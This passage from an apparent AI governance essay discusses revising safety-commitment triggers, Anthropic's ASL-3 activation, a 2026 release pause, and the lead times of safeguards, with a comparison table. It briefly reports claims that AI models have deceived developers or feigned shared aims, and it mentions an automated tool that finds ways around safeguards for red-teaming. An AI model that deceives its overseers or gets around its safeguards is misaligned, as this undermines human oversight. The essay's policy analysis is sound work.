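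Triggers can also change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, argues that people writing triggers in 2020 would have included AI that deceives its developers or pretends to share their aims, and that models have now done or nearly done all of this. It proposes honoring the triggers people would have written then.

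Stages exist so that companies can learn from evidence, so it is sensible to revise a badly drawn threshold. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is correcting a threshold or backing away from its commitment, especially when the company both sets the threshold and gains from raising it. Having an outside reviewer approve changes before a model reaches the old threshold would make this easier to judge.

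An early example of this method working came in May 2025, when Anthropic applied stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, to its model Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for them, though it had not established that it had. The 20 months of preparation probably mattered more than the trigger. The safeguards were ready because Anthropic had promised them in September 2023 and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, had greatly increased hiring to have a reasonable chance of finishing in time.

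On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its policy no longer contained its old promise to pause, so a company can pause without having promised to. Anthropic had other reasons to act, including a statement criticizing its risk-taking that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the chief executive's essay announcing the pause, also proposed principles for legislation. But pausing releases does nothing about the danger from models used inside the company.

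### Sorting the three examples

Staging suits the facility, the testing team and the document file to different degrees. There is now one dated example of how long a testing tool takes to build. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company set a goal in February 2026 to build an automated system that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program combined. It finished in October, seven and a half months later and almost three months ahead of its target. Anthropic already had the staff and the data, so a government starting from nothing would probably take longer.

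No comparable figure exists for the document file, and the entries for sunk share and information are judgments based on what each safeguard consists of. A testing team offers the most information because its results also help estimate when the other two will be needed.

| Safeguard | Lead time | Use if the rule never comes | Sunk share | Information gained by starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened facility | Two to five years at the highest security level; six months is the aim once the slow groundwork is done | High, because thieves want the weights under any law | High for design and construction, lower for land and equipment | Costs and building times, but little about the danger |
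| Testing team | Seven and a half months for one tool at an experienced company; longer for a new team | High, if its skills carry over to new models | Low, mainly recruitment and training | What models can do, which tests work, and when other safeguards are needed |
| Document file for one law | Probably months, once the standards exist | Low, except for the tests and records inside it | Almost all, but the total is small | Gaps in the company's own records |
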